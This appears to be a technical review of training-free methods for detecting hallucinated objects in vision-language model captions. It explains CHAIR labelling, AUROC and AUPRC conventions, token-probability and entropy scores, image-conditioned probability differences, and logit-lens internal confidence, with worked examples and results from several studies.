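# Detecting hallucinated objects from a vision-language model's own confidence, without retraining

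## What an object hallucination is and how a detector is scored

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. When asked to describe a photograph, it sometimes names an object that is not there, an error called object hallucination. A training-free detector tries to catch these objects without retraining the model, using numbers the model already computes, such as the probability it gave the object's name. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from open models of about 4 to 13 billion parameters describing everyday photographs.

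*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al., 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. One captioning system described her as "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench in the photograph. A second system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which is correct. Yet the caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote, and the correct caption scored 0.54. Like the bench, most of the hallucinated objects in the study were plausible for their scenes, such as a surfboard on a beach. A reader who cannot see the picture has no way to notice the mistake. The paper cites earlier work with visually impaired users of automatic captions, many of whom preferred a correct description to a fuller one.

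### From image to word

A vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A connector converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the image vectors and the user's prompt and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in most of the experiments, represents an image with 576 vectors, while the older MiniGPT-4 uses 32 (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*).

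Inside the language model, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the updated vector is called the hidden state of that position. The update relies partly on attention. For each position, the layer computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, adding up to one, and uses the weights to mix in information from those positions. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The weights on the image positions while the model is producing "bench" therefore give a rough measure of how much that step uses the image. Because the image comes before the caption and attention never includes later positions, the hidden states of the image patches stay the same whatever the model goes on to write.

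After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the latest position by its output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, the logit $z$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the next token, $x$ is the image and the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the usual setting in detection studies, the model writes the most probable token, appends it to its input and repeats. The probability depends on the preceding words as well as the image, so after "while sitting on a", a word for a seat is likely whether or not the image shows one.

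Each of these stages produces numbers that a detector can use. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a detector "black box" if it needs only the model's outputs (text, logits or probabilities) and "white box" if it needs hidden states or attention weights. Someone who can access a model only through a company's interface can't use a white-box detector unless the company exposes those internals.

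### The detector's task

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines an object hallucination as an object that the caption mentions but the image does not contain, such as a car in a caption for a picture of an empty street. The definition excludes errors of number, attribute and position, such as calling a blue car red.

The detector works on object mentions, the places in the text where a word names a kind of object. It assigns each mention $o$ a score $s(o, x)$ and compares the score with a threshold $\tau$:

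$$\text{flag } o \text{ as hallucinated if } s(o,x) \ge \tau$$

In this form, a higher score means the object is more likely to be hallucinated, and Chen and colleagues orient all the scores they compare this way. *GLSIM* (Park and Li, 2025) uses the opposite direction. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the likelihood that the object is present, so the detector flags objects that score below the threshold. Changing the sign converts one form into the other without affecting how well the detector works.

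A mention's score depends on a few conventions. Many object names take several tokens, and most studies score only the first. Park and Li also tried the last token and the average of all tokens, which changed their results on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 by less than one percentage point. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, take the highest value over the object's tokens. If a caption names the same object more than once, Park and Li, like Chen and colleagues, score only the first mention, reasoning that a user wants to know whether the object is there at all. A simple search for "table" can match "tablecloth" by mistake, so Chen and colleagues added checks to prevent this.

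### What "training-free" leaves out

A detector is training-free if none of its parameters were fitted to labelled hallucinations. This rules out trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn from examples to detect hallucination from a model's internal state. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trains such probes on hidden states from before the model writes its first word, with another language model labelling the answers to 10,000 questions. On the models where they worked best, the probes ranked a hallucinated answer above a sound one about 93% of the time. They predict whether an answer will contain a hallucination, but not which object is hallucinated. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) trains a classifier that judges individual objects. The term also excludes judge models fine-tuned to detect hallucinations and separate object-detection systems.

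A second vision-language model used as a judge may need no training, but its verdict is not a signal from the model that wrote the caption. It is also slower. When Park and Li had the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 check captions from the 7-billion-parameter version, the procedure took 9.3 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 seconds for their own internal score. Chen and colleagues are stricter and admit only scores that come from the single run that produces the caption. This excludes methods that question the model several times and compare the answers, even though those methods are training-free in the ordinary sense.

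The same signal can be used with or without training. Jiang, Chen and colleagues sum the attention from an object word to the image over layers 5 to 18, average over the heads, and use the result as a score without any training. They also feed the separate attention values for every head into a small neural network, which they train on 80% of their labelled examples.

Even the plain attention sum requires choosing which layers to include. Jiang, Chen and colleagues chose layers 5 to 18 while studying captions of 2,000 photographs, then measured detection on the 1,842 hallucinated and 4,397 real object words from those same captions, so their result probably overstates somewhat how well the score works. Park and Li choose their four settings (two layers, a number of image patches and a weight) on a separate validation set, which is sounder but still uses labels. For models that the original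 papers had not covered, Chen and colleagues searched for the best settings on 500 labelled images. The best range of layers for the attention sum was 1 to 7 in InstructBLIP and 2 to 21 in Qwen3-VL-8B, so the settings do not simply carry over from one model to another. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues also use different thresholds for the same confidence score, 0.1 for LLaVA and 0.2 for InstructBLIP. Choosing a few numbers relies on labels much less than training a classifier with thousands of weights does, but the methods called "training-free" in this literature rarely avoid labelled hallucinations entirely.

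### Labels from annotated photographs

Testing a detector requires knowing which mentions are hallucinated. Almost every study gets these labels from CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for this purpose. CHAIR relies on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Annotators have also outlined and named every object in the photographs that belongs to one of 80 categories.

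A program splits the caption into words, converts each to the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. The program then compares the resulting objects with the true ones, which it collects from both COCO's object outlines and the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that with either source alone, the program counted too many real objects as hallucinated. The outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people writing captions leave out much of what is in view.

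Two rates follow from the labels, one over mentions and one over captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (a person, a phone and the bench), so its CHAIR$_i$ is one third and its CHAIR$_s$ is 1. The systems of 2018 hallucinated an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions, depending on the system. Vision-language models write longer descriptions, which leave more room for error. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues found that 51.1% of captions from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 contained a hallucinated object, and that 14.6% of its object mentions were hallucinated.

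These rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same kind of photograph, the average length rose from 64 words to 91 and CHAIR$_i$ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. The extra length probably explains part of the increase, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in captions. MultiModal-GPT had a slightly higher rate than LLaVA with the short-caption prompt and a slightly lower one with the brief-description prompt.

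A detector is scored against the label on each mention, but only objects in a fixed list of categories get labels. COCO has no category for lamp posts, so a hallucinated lamp post gets no label and the detector's output for it doesn't count towards the results. Some researchers therefore also use Objects365, which has 365 categories and more annotations per image. In Park and Li's experiments, 22% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B named in COCO photographs were hallucinated, compared with 41% in Objects365 photographs. CHAIR also mislabels some mentions, including those that name an object without claiming it is in the picture.

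### Scoring the detector

Given a score and a label for every mention, most papers report two measures that cover all thresholds, because the number of mistakes at any single threshold depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose a caption of a street scene names six objects, two of which are not in the image, and a detector scores them as follows.

| Object named | In the image? | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
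| handbag | yes | 0.9 |
| bench | no | 0.8 |
| car | yes | 0.6 |
| dog | no | 0.5 |
| cell phone | yes | 0.2 |
| person | yes | 0.1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated mention a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Two absent objects and four real ones make eight pairs. The absent bench scores higher than the car, the phone and the person, and the absent dog scores higher than the phone and the person. The detector therefore ranks five of the eight pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

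The dog scores lower than the handbag and the car, which really are in the image, so any threshold low enough to catch the dog also flags them. A hallucinated object is a confident hallucination with respect to a score if that score ranks it among the real objects, as happens here. Another score might rank the same dog above every real object.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of hallucinated mentions that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged mentions that are hallucinated. The area is usually computed by going down the list from the most suspicious mention and averaging the precision at each hallucinated one. Precision is 1/2 at the bench and 2/4 at the dog, so the AUPRC is 50%. A detector that guessed at random would score about 33% on a long list with the same mix, because a third of the mentions are hallucinated.

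We can also count the real objects as the positive class, the one the detector is supposed to find, and go up the list from the bottom. The precision is then 1 at the person, 1 at the phone, 3/4 at the car and 4/6 at the handbag, which averages to 85% for the same detector. Guessing would now score 67%. The AUROC is still 62.5% because it is computed from the same eight pairs.

Published papers differ in just this respect. Park and Li and both groups led by a Jiang count real objects as positive. Chen and colleagues treat hallucinated objects as the positive class, and *MetaToken* codes them as 1 and real objects as 0. The effect is plain where two papers test the same detector on the same model. For GLSim, the similarity score that Park and Li propose, on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5,000 COCO photographs, the results were:

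| | Positive class | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Li | real objects | 83.7% | 94.2% | 78% |
| Chen and colleagues | hallucinated objects | 83.5% | 60.7% | 25% |

The AUROCs agree to within 0.2 points, but the AUPRCs are more than thirty points apart. Even a weak score can also get a high AUPRC under the first convention. The weakest one in Park and Li's comparison on this model reached an AUPRC of 84.9% with an AUROC of only 63.7%.

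The guessing level depends on the photographs as well as on the convention. On Objects365, where LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates more of the objects it names, GLSim's AUPRC drops to 74.6% and the guessing level drops to 59%. GLSim's margin over guessing is about 15 points, much the same as on COCO, even though the room for improvement over guessing is nearly twice as large. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the mix of real and hallucinated objects, falls from 83.7% on COCO to 72.6%.

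## Token probability and entropy

The simplest detectors reuse the probabilities from which the model picks each word. If a model wrote "bench" after giving the word a probability of only 10%, the bench is more suspect than an object whose name had a probability of 90%. Two scores are based on this idea, and neither needs hidden states or attention weights.

### The two scores

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

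$$\text{NLL}(y_t) = -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of 1 has an NLL of 0, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69. Sorting mentions by increasing NLL gives the same order as sorting them by decreasing probability, so the logarithm doesn't affect AUROC. It is convenient because adding the NLLs of successive tokens gives the NLL of the whole sequence.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary at that step:

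$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. An even choice between two tokens therefore has an entropy of about 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

Entropy is the average NLL of all the tokens the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike the NLL of the written token, it doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. This difference matters less under greedy decoding, because the model always writes the token with the lowest NLL. The NLL therefore can't exceed the entropy, and the two tend to rise together. When Chen and colleagues tested both on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROCs were 72.4% for NLL and 73.4% for entropy.

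### From word-pieces to objects

The model assigns probabilities to tokens, but the detector has to score objects, whose names are often several tokens long. The probability of a name is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the name's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of its tokens' NLLs. Scoring only the first token, as most studies do, can give a very different score.

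Suppose a model describing a ski slope generates "snowboard" as two tokens. It assigns "snow" a probability of 0.90, because snow covers the slope and several likely words begin with "snow", but then assigns "board" only 0.35.

| Rule | NLL of "snowboard" |
|---|---|
| First piece only | 0.11 |
| Sum (the whole word) | 1.16 |
| Mean over the pieces | 0.58 |
| Least probable piece | 1.05 |

Judged only by the probability of its first piece, the snowboard looks almost certain, although the model was quite unsure about it. Averaging, by contrast, can hide uncertainty about the first piece of a long name when the remaining pieces are predictable. If the first of three pieces has a probability of 0.40 and the other two have 0.99, the mean NLL is 0.31. A one-piece name with a probability of 0.40 has an NLL of 0.92, so averaging makes the longer name look much less likely to be hallucinated. Using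 the probability of the least probable piece avoids both problems, but a name with more pieces has more chances to contain an improbable one.

The detector also needs a rule for repeated mentions. Once a caption has named a bench, the model assigns "bench" a higher probability in later sentences, whether or not the photograph shows one. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues score only the first mention, which they expect to be the most suspicious. *HaloProbe* (2026) scores every mention, combining the model's confidence and attention with the word's position, the number of times the object recurs and whether this is its first mention.

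### Early evidence from captions

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) found in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that hallucinated objects tend to have lower probabilities than real ones. They had MiniGPT-4 describe 200 photographs from COCO's test images, computed the NLL of each object word, which they called its uncertainty score, and plotted the scores of hallucinated and real objects separately. The paper also calls this score "entropy" at one point, so NLL and entropy are not always distinguished in this literature. Most of the hallucinated objects had high uncertainty, and real objects were more common at the low end. The paper gives no AUROC for the score, so we can't tell from the plot how well NLL would work as a detector.

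Zhou and colleagues used the score as one part of LURE, a system that corrects captions. LURE replaces uncertain nouns, and objects that come late in the caption, with placeholders. A second vision-language model, fine-tuned on captions into which GPT-3.5 had inserted errors, then uses the image to fill in or remove each placeholder. LURE reduced the share of MiniGPT-4 captions containing a hallucinated object from 26.8% to 19.7%. A version trained and run without the uncertainty score reached 21.2%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the score. Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem about uncertainty, but it concerns how to choose training examples for a simplified classifier and doesn't show that uncertain words name absent objects.

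*First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of the 1,004 images in the AMBER benchmark, entropy averaged 3.27 at hallucinated object nouns and 1.95 at real ones. The gap was almost as large between nouns that followed "a" (3.19) and nouns that followed "the" (2.00), whether or not they named real objects. A likely explanation is that "a" usually introduces something new, so many nouns could come next, while "the" often refers back to something the caption has already named.

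The paper's counts imply that object nouns were also hallucinated more often after "a" (about 23%) than after "the" (6%). Some of the difference in entropy between real and hallucinated objects may therefore come from the kind of phrase they appear in. Separating the two effects would require comparing real and hallucinated nouns after the same article, which the averages don't do.

### Token confidence as a test of a caption

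A captioning model can also score a caption it did not write. Given the image and the finished caption, it computes the probability of each token in turn. Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues did this in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* with OFA, an open model they fine-tuned on COCO's human captions. They averaged the probabilities over the caption, or over particular words, and compared the result with OFA's image-text matching score, a single number for how well a whole caption fits an image.

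The first test used Winoground, a set of 400 examples. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption describes a mug in grass and the second describes grass in a mug. The largest OFA model picked the right image for both captions in 10.25% of the examples using the matching score and in 27% using token probabilities, although guessing would have achieved 25%. Token probabilities did slightly worse than the matching score at picking the right caption for each image, at 29.25% against 30.75%. The second test used SVO-Probes, where the model has to decide which of two images fits a caption. The probability of the verb alone gave the right answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the matching score.

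Token probabilities thus helped when the caption stayed the same and only the image changed. In that comparison, the sentence's effect on a word's probability is the same for both images and cancels out. When the captions differ, that effect remains, which probably explains why the advantage disappeared. A hallucination detector faces this harder case, since it has to compare different words in different sentences, often about a single image.

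Petryk and colleagues then used token confidence to reduce hallucinations. OFA produced 25 candidate captions for each image. They checked the candidates from most to least probable and kept the first in which no object word fell below a confidence threshold. If none passed, they kept the original caption. They ran this procedure once with the raw token probability and once with a confidence estimator, a small network trained to predict whether a token would match the human captions. The table gives the share of captions with a hallucinated object.

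| OFA model | Original captions | Selected by raw probability | Selected by trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.79% | 1.81% | 1.74% |
| Base | 3.78% | 2.47% | 2.05% |
| Tiny | 11.01% | 9.87% | 8.79% |

Raw probability achieved nearly all of the improvement in the large model and about half in the smallest. The trained estimator also used extra captions that OFA had not seen. Training the large OFA model itself on those captions was more effective. Selection by raw probability then brought the rate down to 1.49%, lower than the trained estimator achieved with the original model.

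This is good evidence that token probabilities carry information about hallucination, but it comes from an easier setting than most detection studies use. OFA wrote short captions in a style it had been trained on with 80,000 COCO images, and few of them contained a hallucinated object, whereas about half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's longer captions do. The method also chose from 25 captions and used labelled data to set the threshold. Petryk and colleagues also point out that the probabilities are uncalibrated, so words with a probability of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times out of ten.

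### The next word and the presence of an object

A token probability is the chance that a word comes next, given the image and the text so far. This differs from the chance that the object is in the image. The two are often both high, since a dog in the image makes "dog" a likely word, but one can be high while the other is low.

Consider an invented example with two photographs. One shows a cat on a couch, and the model has written "a cat sleeping on a". The other shows a kitchen without a table, and the model has written "next to the dining". The model gives the next words these probabilities:

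| | Real couch | Absent table |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word probabilities | couch 0.48, sofa 0.44, bed 0.08 | table 0.97, room 0.02, area 0.01 |
| NLL of the word written | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.92 | 0.15 |

Both scores rank the pair the wrong way round, which makes the table a confident hallucination with respect to NLL and entropy alike.

These probabilities are reasonable as predictions of the next word. After "dining", the word "table" is nearly certain in a description of any kitchen. The model in effect chose the table one word earlier, when it wrote "dining", and the probability of that word may well have been lower. A detector that treats "dining table" as a single name and scores its first token would use that earlier probability. But words that are not in any list of object names can also make the next object nearly certain, as when "a man riding a wave on his" leads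 to "surfboard".

Real objects can also have low probabilities because several of them could be named next. Suppose a cup, a plate, a fork and a knife are all in plain view, and the caption so far is "On the table there is a". The probability that each object is present could be close to one for all four, but the probabilities of the next word have to add up to one. If the model divides that total equally among the four objects, each gets a probability of 0.25 and an NLL of 1.39, almost twice that of the couch.

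Han, Cho and Hong (2026) make the same distinction for whole statements in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*. A model can give a statement high probability because it is linguistically plausible, or because the model has learned to expect it, even when little in the image supports it.

Chen and colleagues tested how the preceding text affects NLL and entropy. They took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later, removed all the earlier sentences, and recomputed both scores. The image and the object stayed the same, but on LLaVA-1.5-13B both scores rose on average, making the objects look more likely to be hallucinated. The scores also rose when the researchers replaced the earlier sentences with bland filler, such as a remark that the composition is quite balanced. They suggest that both scores respond to how well a word fits the preceding text, so even a correct word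 becomes less predictable when that text is removed.

NLL and entropy also depend on the image. When Chen and colleagues kept the captions but replaced the photographs with a blank grey image, neither measure did better than guessing on the same model. A token probability therefore combines evidence from the image with expectations from the text, and we can't tell from the probability alone how much each contributed.

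### Synonyms, rare names and sampling

The couch scores high partly because it has two common names. Adding the probabilities of "couch" and "sofa" removes this effect, giving 0.92 for the object and leaving 0.08 for "bed". The NLL drops from 0.73 to 0.08 and the entropy from 0.92 to 0.28, but the real couch still looks more suspicious than the absent table, which has an NLL of 0.03 and an entropy of 0.15. Merging synonyms corrects for uncertainty about what to call an object, but it can't lower the model's confidence in a word that the text has made almost inevitable.

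Rare names are harder to correct for, because a precise name competes with more common words that are less accurate or wrong. In one of Petryk and colleagues' examples, OFA's most probable caption placed a black bird on a "metal chair". A less probable candidate had the correct "wrought iron fence", but selecting it required the trained estimator. Rare names also tend to have more tokens, so summing the NLLs often penalises them further. Tests based on COCO's 80 everyday categories contain few such names and probably understate the problem.

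Whether NLL can expose a mistake also depends on the decoding method. If the model samples its words instead of always taking the most probable one, it will write "bed" in 8% of its captions of the cat. The word then has an NLL of 2.53, well above the 0.73 of "couch", so NLL separates the mistake from the correct answer. Entropy can't separate them, because it is 0.92 whichever word the model draws.

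Greedy decoding never writes "bed" in this example, so it avoids the kind of hallucination that NLL detects most easily. The remaining hallucinations are absent objects that were the model's first choice. Zhou and colleagues found many of these when they compared sampled and greedy captions from six models. With greedy decoding, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 7.3% to 6.6% in MiniGPT-4 and from 11.3% to 10.0% in LLaVA. It did not change in LLaMA-Adapter, and it did not fall by as much as a quarter in any model. Sampling was the default in that paper. If the 200 descriptions behind its uncertainty plot were also sampled, some of the uncertain hallucinations in the plot were words that were not the model's first choice, and NLL would separate hallucinated objects from real ones less well under greedy decoding.

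### Probabilities with and without the image

One way to isolate the image's contribution is to compute the probability of the same words twice, with the image and without it. Han and colleagues replace the image with an input of zeros, $I_0$, and take the average difference over the tokens of a statement $c$:

$$E(c) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{j=1}^{|c|} \Big[ \ln p(c_j \mid I, x, h, c_{<j}) - \ln p(c_j \mid I_0, x, h, c_{<j}) \Big]$$

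Here $I$ is the image, $x$ is now the prompt alone, $h$ is the text before the statement, and $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the statement. A positive value means the image made the statement more likely. The words are the same on both sides, as in the tests where Petryk and colleagues changed only the image, so much of the text's effect cancels out.

Han and colleagues apply this to whole sentences, but the invented example shows how it would work for single words. Suppose that without the photograph, "couch" has a probability of 0.06 after "a cat sleeping on a", while "table" still has 0.97 after "dining". The difference is 2.08 for the couch and zero for the table, so the real object scores higher than the hallucinated one. However, a real table would also score zero, because "dining" already makes "table" almost certain. A value near zero means that the image made little difference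 to the word's probability, which can happen whether or not the object is there. Han and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence relative to the empty input, rather than as a measure of whether a statement is correct.

In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025) tested next-token probabilities (NTPs) computed with and without the image on 1,400 short statements, such as "There is a handbag". Annotators derived the statements from descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 and judged 42.9% of them to be hallucinated. For each statement, the researchers took the NTPs of the matching part of the description, usually a sentence or clause. They then fed the description back into the model without the image or the prompt and recorded the probabilities again.

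Tokens that were likely with the image were mostly likely without it, and the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities averaged 0.744 within a statement's passage. Much of this similarity probably reflects grammar, since words like "of" and "the" are easy to predict either way. The correlation doesn't separately measure how closely the probabilities of object names agree.

Azachi and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 1,000 labelled statements, so their method is not training-free. The classifiers used features such as the mean and spread of each passage's probabilities, and reached AUROCs of only 59% to 61% on held-out statements. Adding the probabilities computed without the image raised this to between 60% and 62%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average probabilities of passages with and without hallucinations overlapped heavily.

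These results are much weaker than the AUROCs of about 72% that Chen and colleagues obtained for individual object words, but the two tasks differ. A passage can run to 42 tokens, so averaging over all of them gives little weight to the one or two that name the object. The statements also include wrong colours and wrong relations between objects. The researchers kept only descriptions with at least one hallucination, so every true statement came from a description that was wrong elsewhere. The study is therefore stronger evidence against averaging probabilities over a sentence than against using the probability of the object's name.

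## Confidence read from the image patches

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues proposed a score that measures how strongly any image patch's hidden state predicts the object's name. The model computes these hidden states before it writes anything, so the score, unlike token probability, does not depend on the caption.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix, which normally comes after the last layer, to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Researchers have used it since 2020 to inspect text-only language models, where it shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For an image patch, it works as follows:

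1. Run the model on the image and take the hidden state $h_l(k_i)$ of patch $i$ after layer $l$.
2. Multiply it by the output matrix $W_U$, which gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Turn the logits into probabilities with softmax.
4. Look up the probability of the object's name.

The method can work because each layer adds an update to the vector it receives instead of building a new one. The matrix meant for the last layer can therefore often decode a vector from a middle layer, but not always. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, its output can be hard to interpret, because different layers may represent the same feature differently.

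The lens also works on image patches, which is more surprising because training never requires the model to output a word at those positions. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the lens produced nothing informative for patches of a plate in the early layers, but produced "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards.

### Internal confidence

Jiang and colleagues apply the lens to every patch at every layer and keep the highest probability that the object's name receives anywhere:

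$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\; p_{l,i}(o)$$

Here $p_{l,i}(o)$ is the probability of object $o$ computed by the four steps above for patch $i$ after layer $l$. The maximum is taken over all layers and patches, and also over the tokens of the object's name if it has several. The result, $c_o$, is called the internal confidence of object $o$. A low value suggests that the object is hallucinated.

Internal confidence does not depend on the caption. In the invented kitchen without a table, the model gave "table" a probability of 0.97 because it had just written "dining", but that word does not affect internal confidence. If the highest probability for "table" across all patches and layers is 0.03, the score is 0.03 wherever the word appears in the caption. Chen and colleagues found that deleting the earlier sentences of a caption changed the scores of the four other white-box methods they tested, but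 not internal confidence. Because the caption isn't needed, a detector could compute the score for every object name before the model starts writing.

### How well it detects hallucinated objects

Jiang and colleagues first computed internal confidence for all 80 COCO categories in 5,000 photographs and found that it was higher for objects in the photograph than for absent ones. However, this comparison is easier than detecting hallucinations, because a model never mentions most absent objects, and a zebra is easier to rule out in a kitchen than a table is.

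The detection test was harder because it used only objects that the models had named. The 7-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 captioned 5,000 COCO photographs, and the researchers compared each model's internal confidence with its output probability for the same objects. Average precision is another name for AUPRC, and real objects are the positive class here.

| Model | Measure | Output probability | Internal confidence | Relative gain |
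|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Average precision | 0.53 | 0.78 | 47% |
| InstructBLIP | AUROC | 0.55 | 0.83 | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Average precision | 0.49 | 0.60 | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | AUROC | 0.47 | 0.68 | 45% |

The last column gives the improvements relative to the baseline, as the paper reports them. LLaVA's AUROC of 0.68 is 45% higher than the baseline's 0.47, an absolute difference of 0.21. The gains also look large because the baseline was weak. On LLaVA, output probability did slightly worse than guessing.

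Other researchers have found output probability more useful than that. Park and Li, Chen and colleagues, and Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Lens Score*, all ran the same kind of comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B with COCO photographs. Their AUROCs were:

| Study | Output probability | Internal confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 47% | 68% | 21 |
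| Park and Li | 63.7% | 72.9% | 9.2 |
| Lai and colleagues | 65.2% | 73.5% | 8.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | 72.4% | 78.6% | 6.2 |

One likely reason for the low baseline is that Jiang and colleagues used the highest probability among an object's tokens, while the other studies used the first token's probability. A model is nearly certain of "table" once it has written "dining", so using the highest probability makes the whole name look certain.

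The average precisions are harder to compare with other work because the test set probably didn't have a natural mix of real and hallucinated objects. Output probability did little better than guessing, so its average precisions near 0.5 suggest that about half the test mentions were real. In another of the paper's experiments on 5,000 COCO photographs, about three quarters of the objects the two models named were real. This difference in mix doesn't affect the AUROCs.

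Internal confidence beat output probability on most other models too, but by less than the original percentages suggest. In Jiang and colleagues' follow-up on 500 images, internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.66 for output probability on LLaVA-NeXT, and 0.83 against 0.73 on Cambrian-1. Across the six models that Chen and colleagues tested, internal confidence averaged 76.2% and output probability 70.3%. Lai and colleagues found one exception, mPLUG-Owl3-8B, where internal confidence scored 65.1% and output probability 66.1%.

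Internal confidence also held up fairly well on Objects365, which covers a wider range of objects than COCO. In Park and Li's tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was about 4 points lower on Objects365 than on COCO, while that of their own method, GLSim, was 11 points lower. GLSim still scored higher on Objects365, at 72.6% against 68.7%.

### Evidence that the signal is visual

If internal confidence reflects what is in the picture, the patches that predict "dog" should be the ones showing the dog. Jiang and colleagues checked this with LLaVA, whose 576 patches form a 24 × 24 grid laid over the image. For each patch, they took the highest probability of the object's name across all layers, which gave a rough heat map of the object. They then thresholded the map to get an outline and compared it with outlines people had drawn.

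The outlines classified 76.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3% for outlines made from the model's attention weights. Their average overlap with the true outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 54.3%, compared with 39.3% for attention. This was about as good as a specialised method that used only the image encoder. The model wasn't trained to outline objects, so the result is good evidence that the patches contain information about what they show. The test only covered objects that were present, so it didn't measure how often patches produce predictions of absent objects.

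The patch signal also affects what the model writes. For each object, Jiang and colleagues removed the component of the patches' hidden states that lay along the object's text vector, then had the model caption the image again. In LLaVA, this eliminated 86% of the hallucinated objects but only 7% of the real ones, which suggests that hallucinated objects are represented more weakly in the patches.

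This editing method, not the detection test, uses the thresholds of 0.1 for LLaVA and 0.2 for InstructBLIP. Before the model wrote its final caption, the researchers erased from the patches any object with an internal confidence below the threshold. They accepted that this would include some real objects, because the edit rarely removed those from the caption. On 500 photographs, the edit reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 583 to 444 in LLaVA and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP. The thresholds for LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1 were 0.4 and 0.3, so the same internal confidence means different things in different models.

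### The problem with taking a maximum

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 patches and 32 layers, which makes 18,432 readings for every object name. Internal confidence keeps the highest and ignores the rest. Suppose an absent object had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a stray high value at each reading, independently of the others. The chance of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{18{,}432} \approx 0.84$$

A detector that almost never errs on a single patch could therefore give most absent objects a high score. The readings are not fully independent, because neighbouring patches often show the same thing and each layer changes the hidden state only gradually. If they were equivalent to only 1,000 independent readings, the chance of a high score for an absent object would drop to about 10%. Still, more readings can only raise the maximum. A low internal confidence means that no patch predicted the word at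 any layer, while a high one may come from a single patch.

The test results fit this explanation. Park and Li found the highest AUROC for internal confidence on MiniGPT-4, which has 32 image vectors, compared with 576 in LLaVA. Chen and colleagues found the highest AUROC on InstructBLIP, which also compresses the image into a small number of vectors. Both models differ from LLaVA in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of readings.

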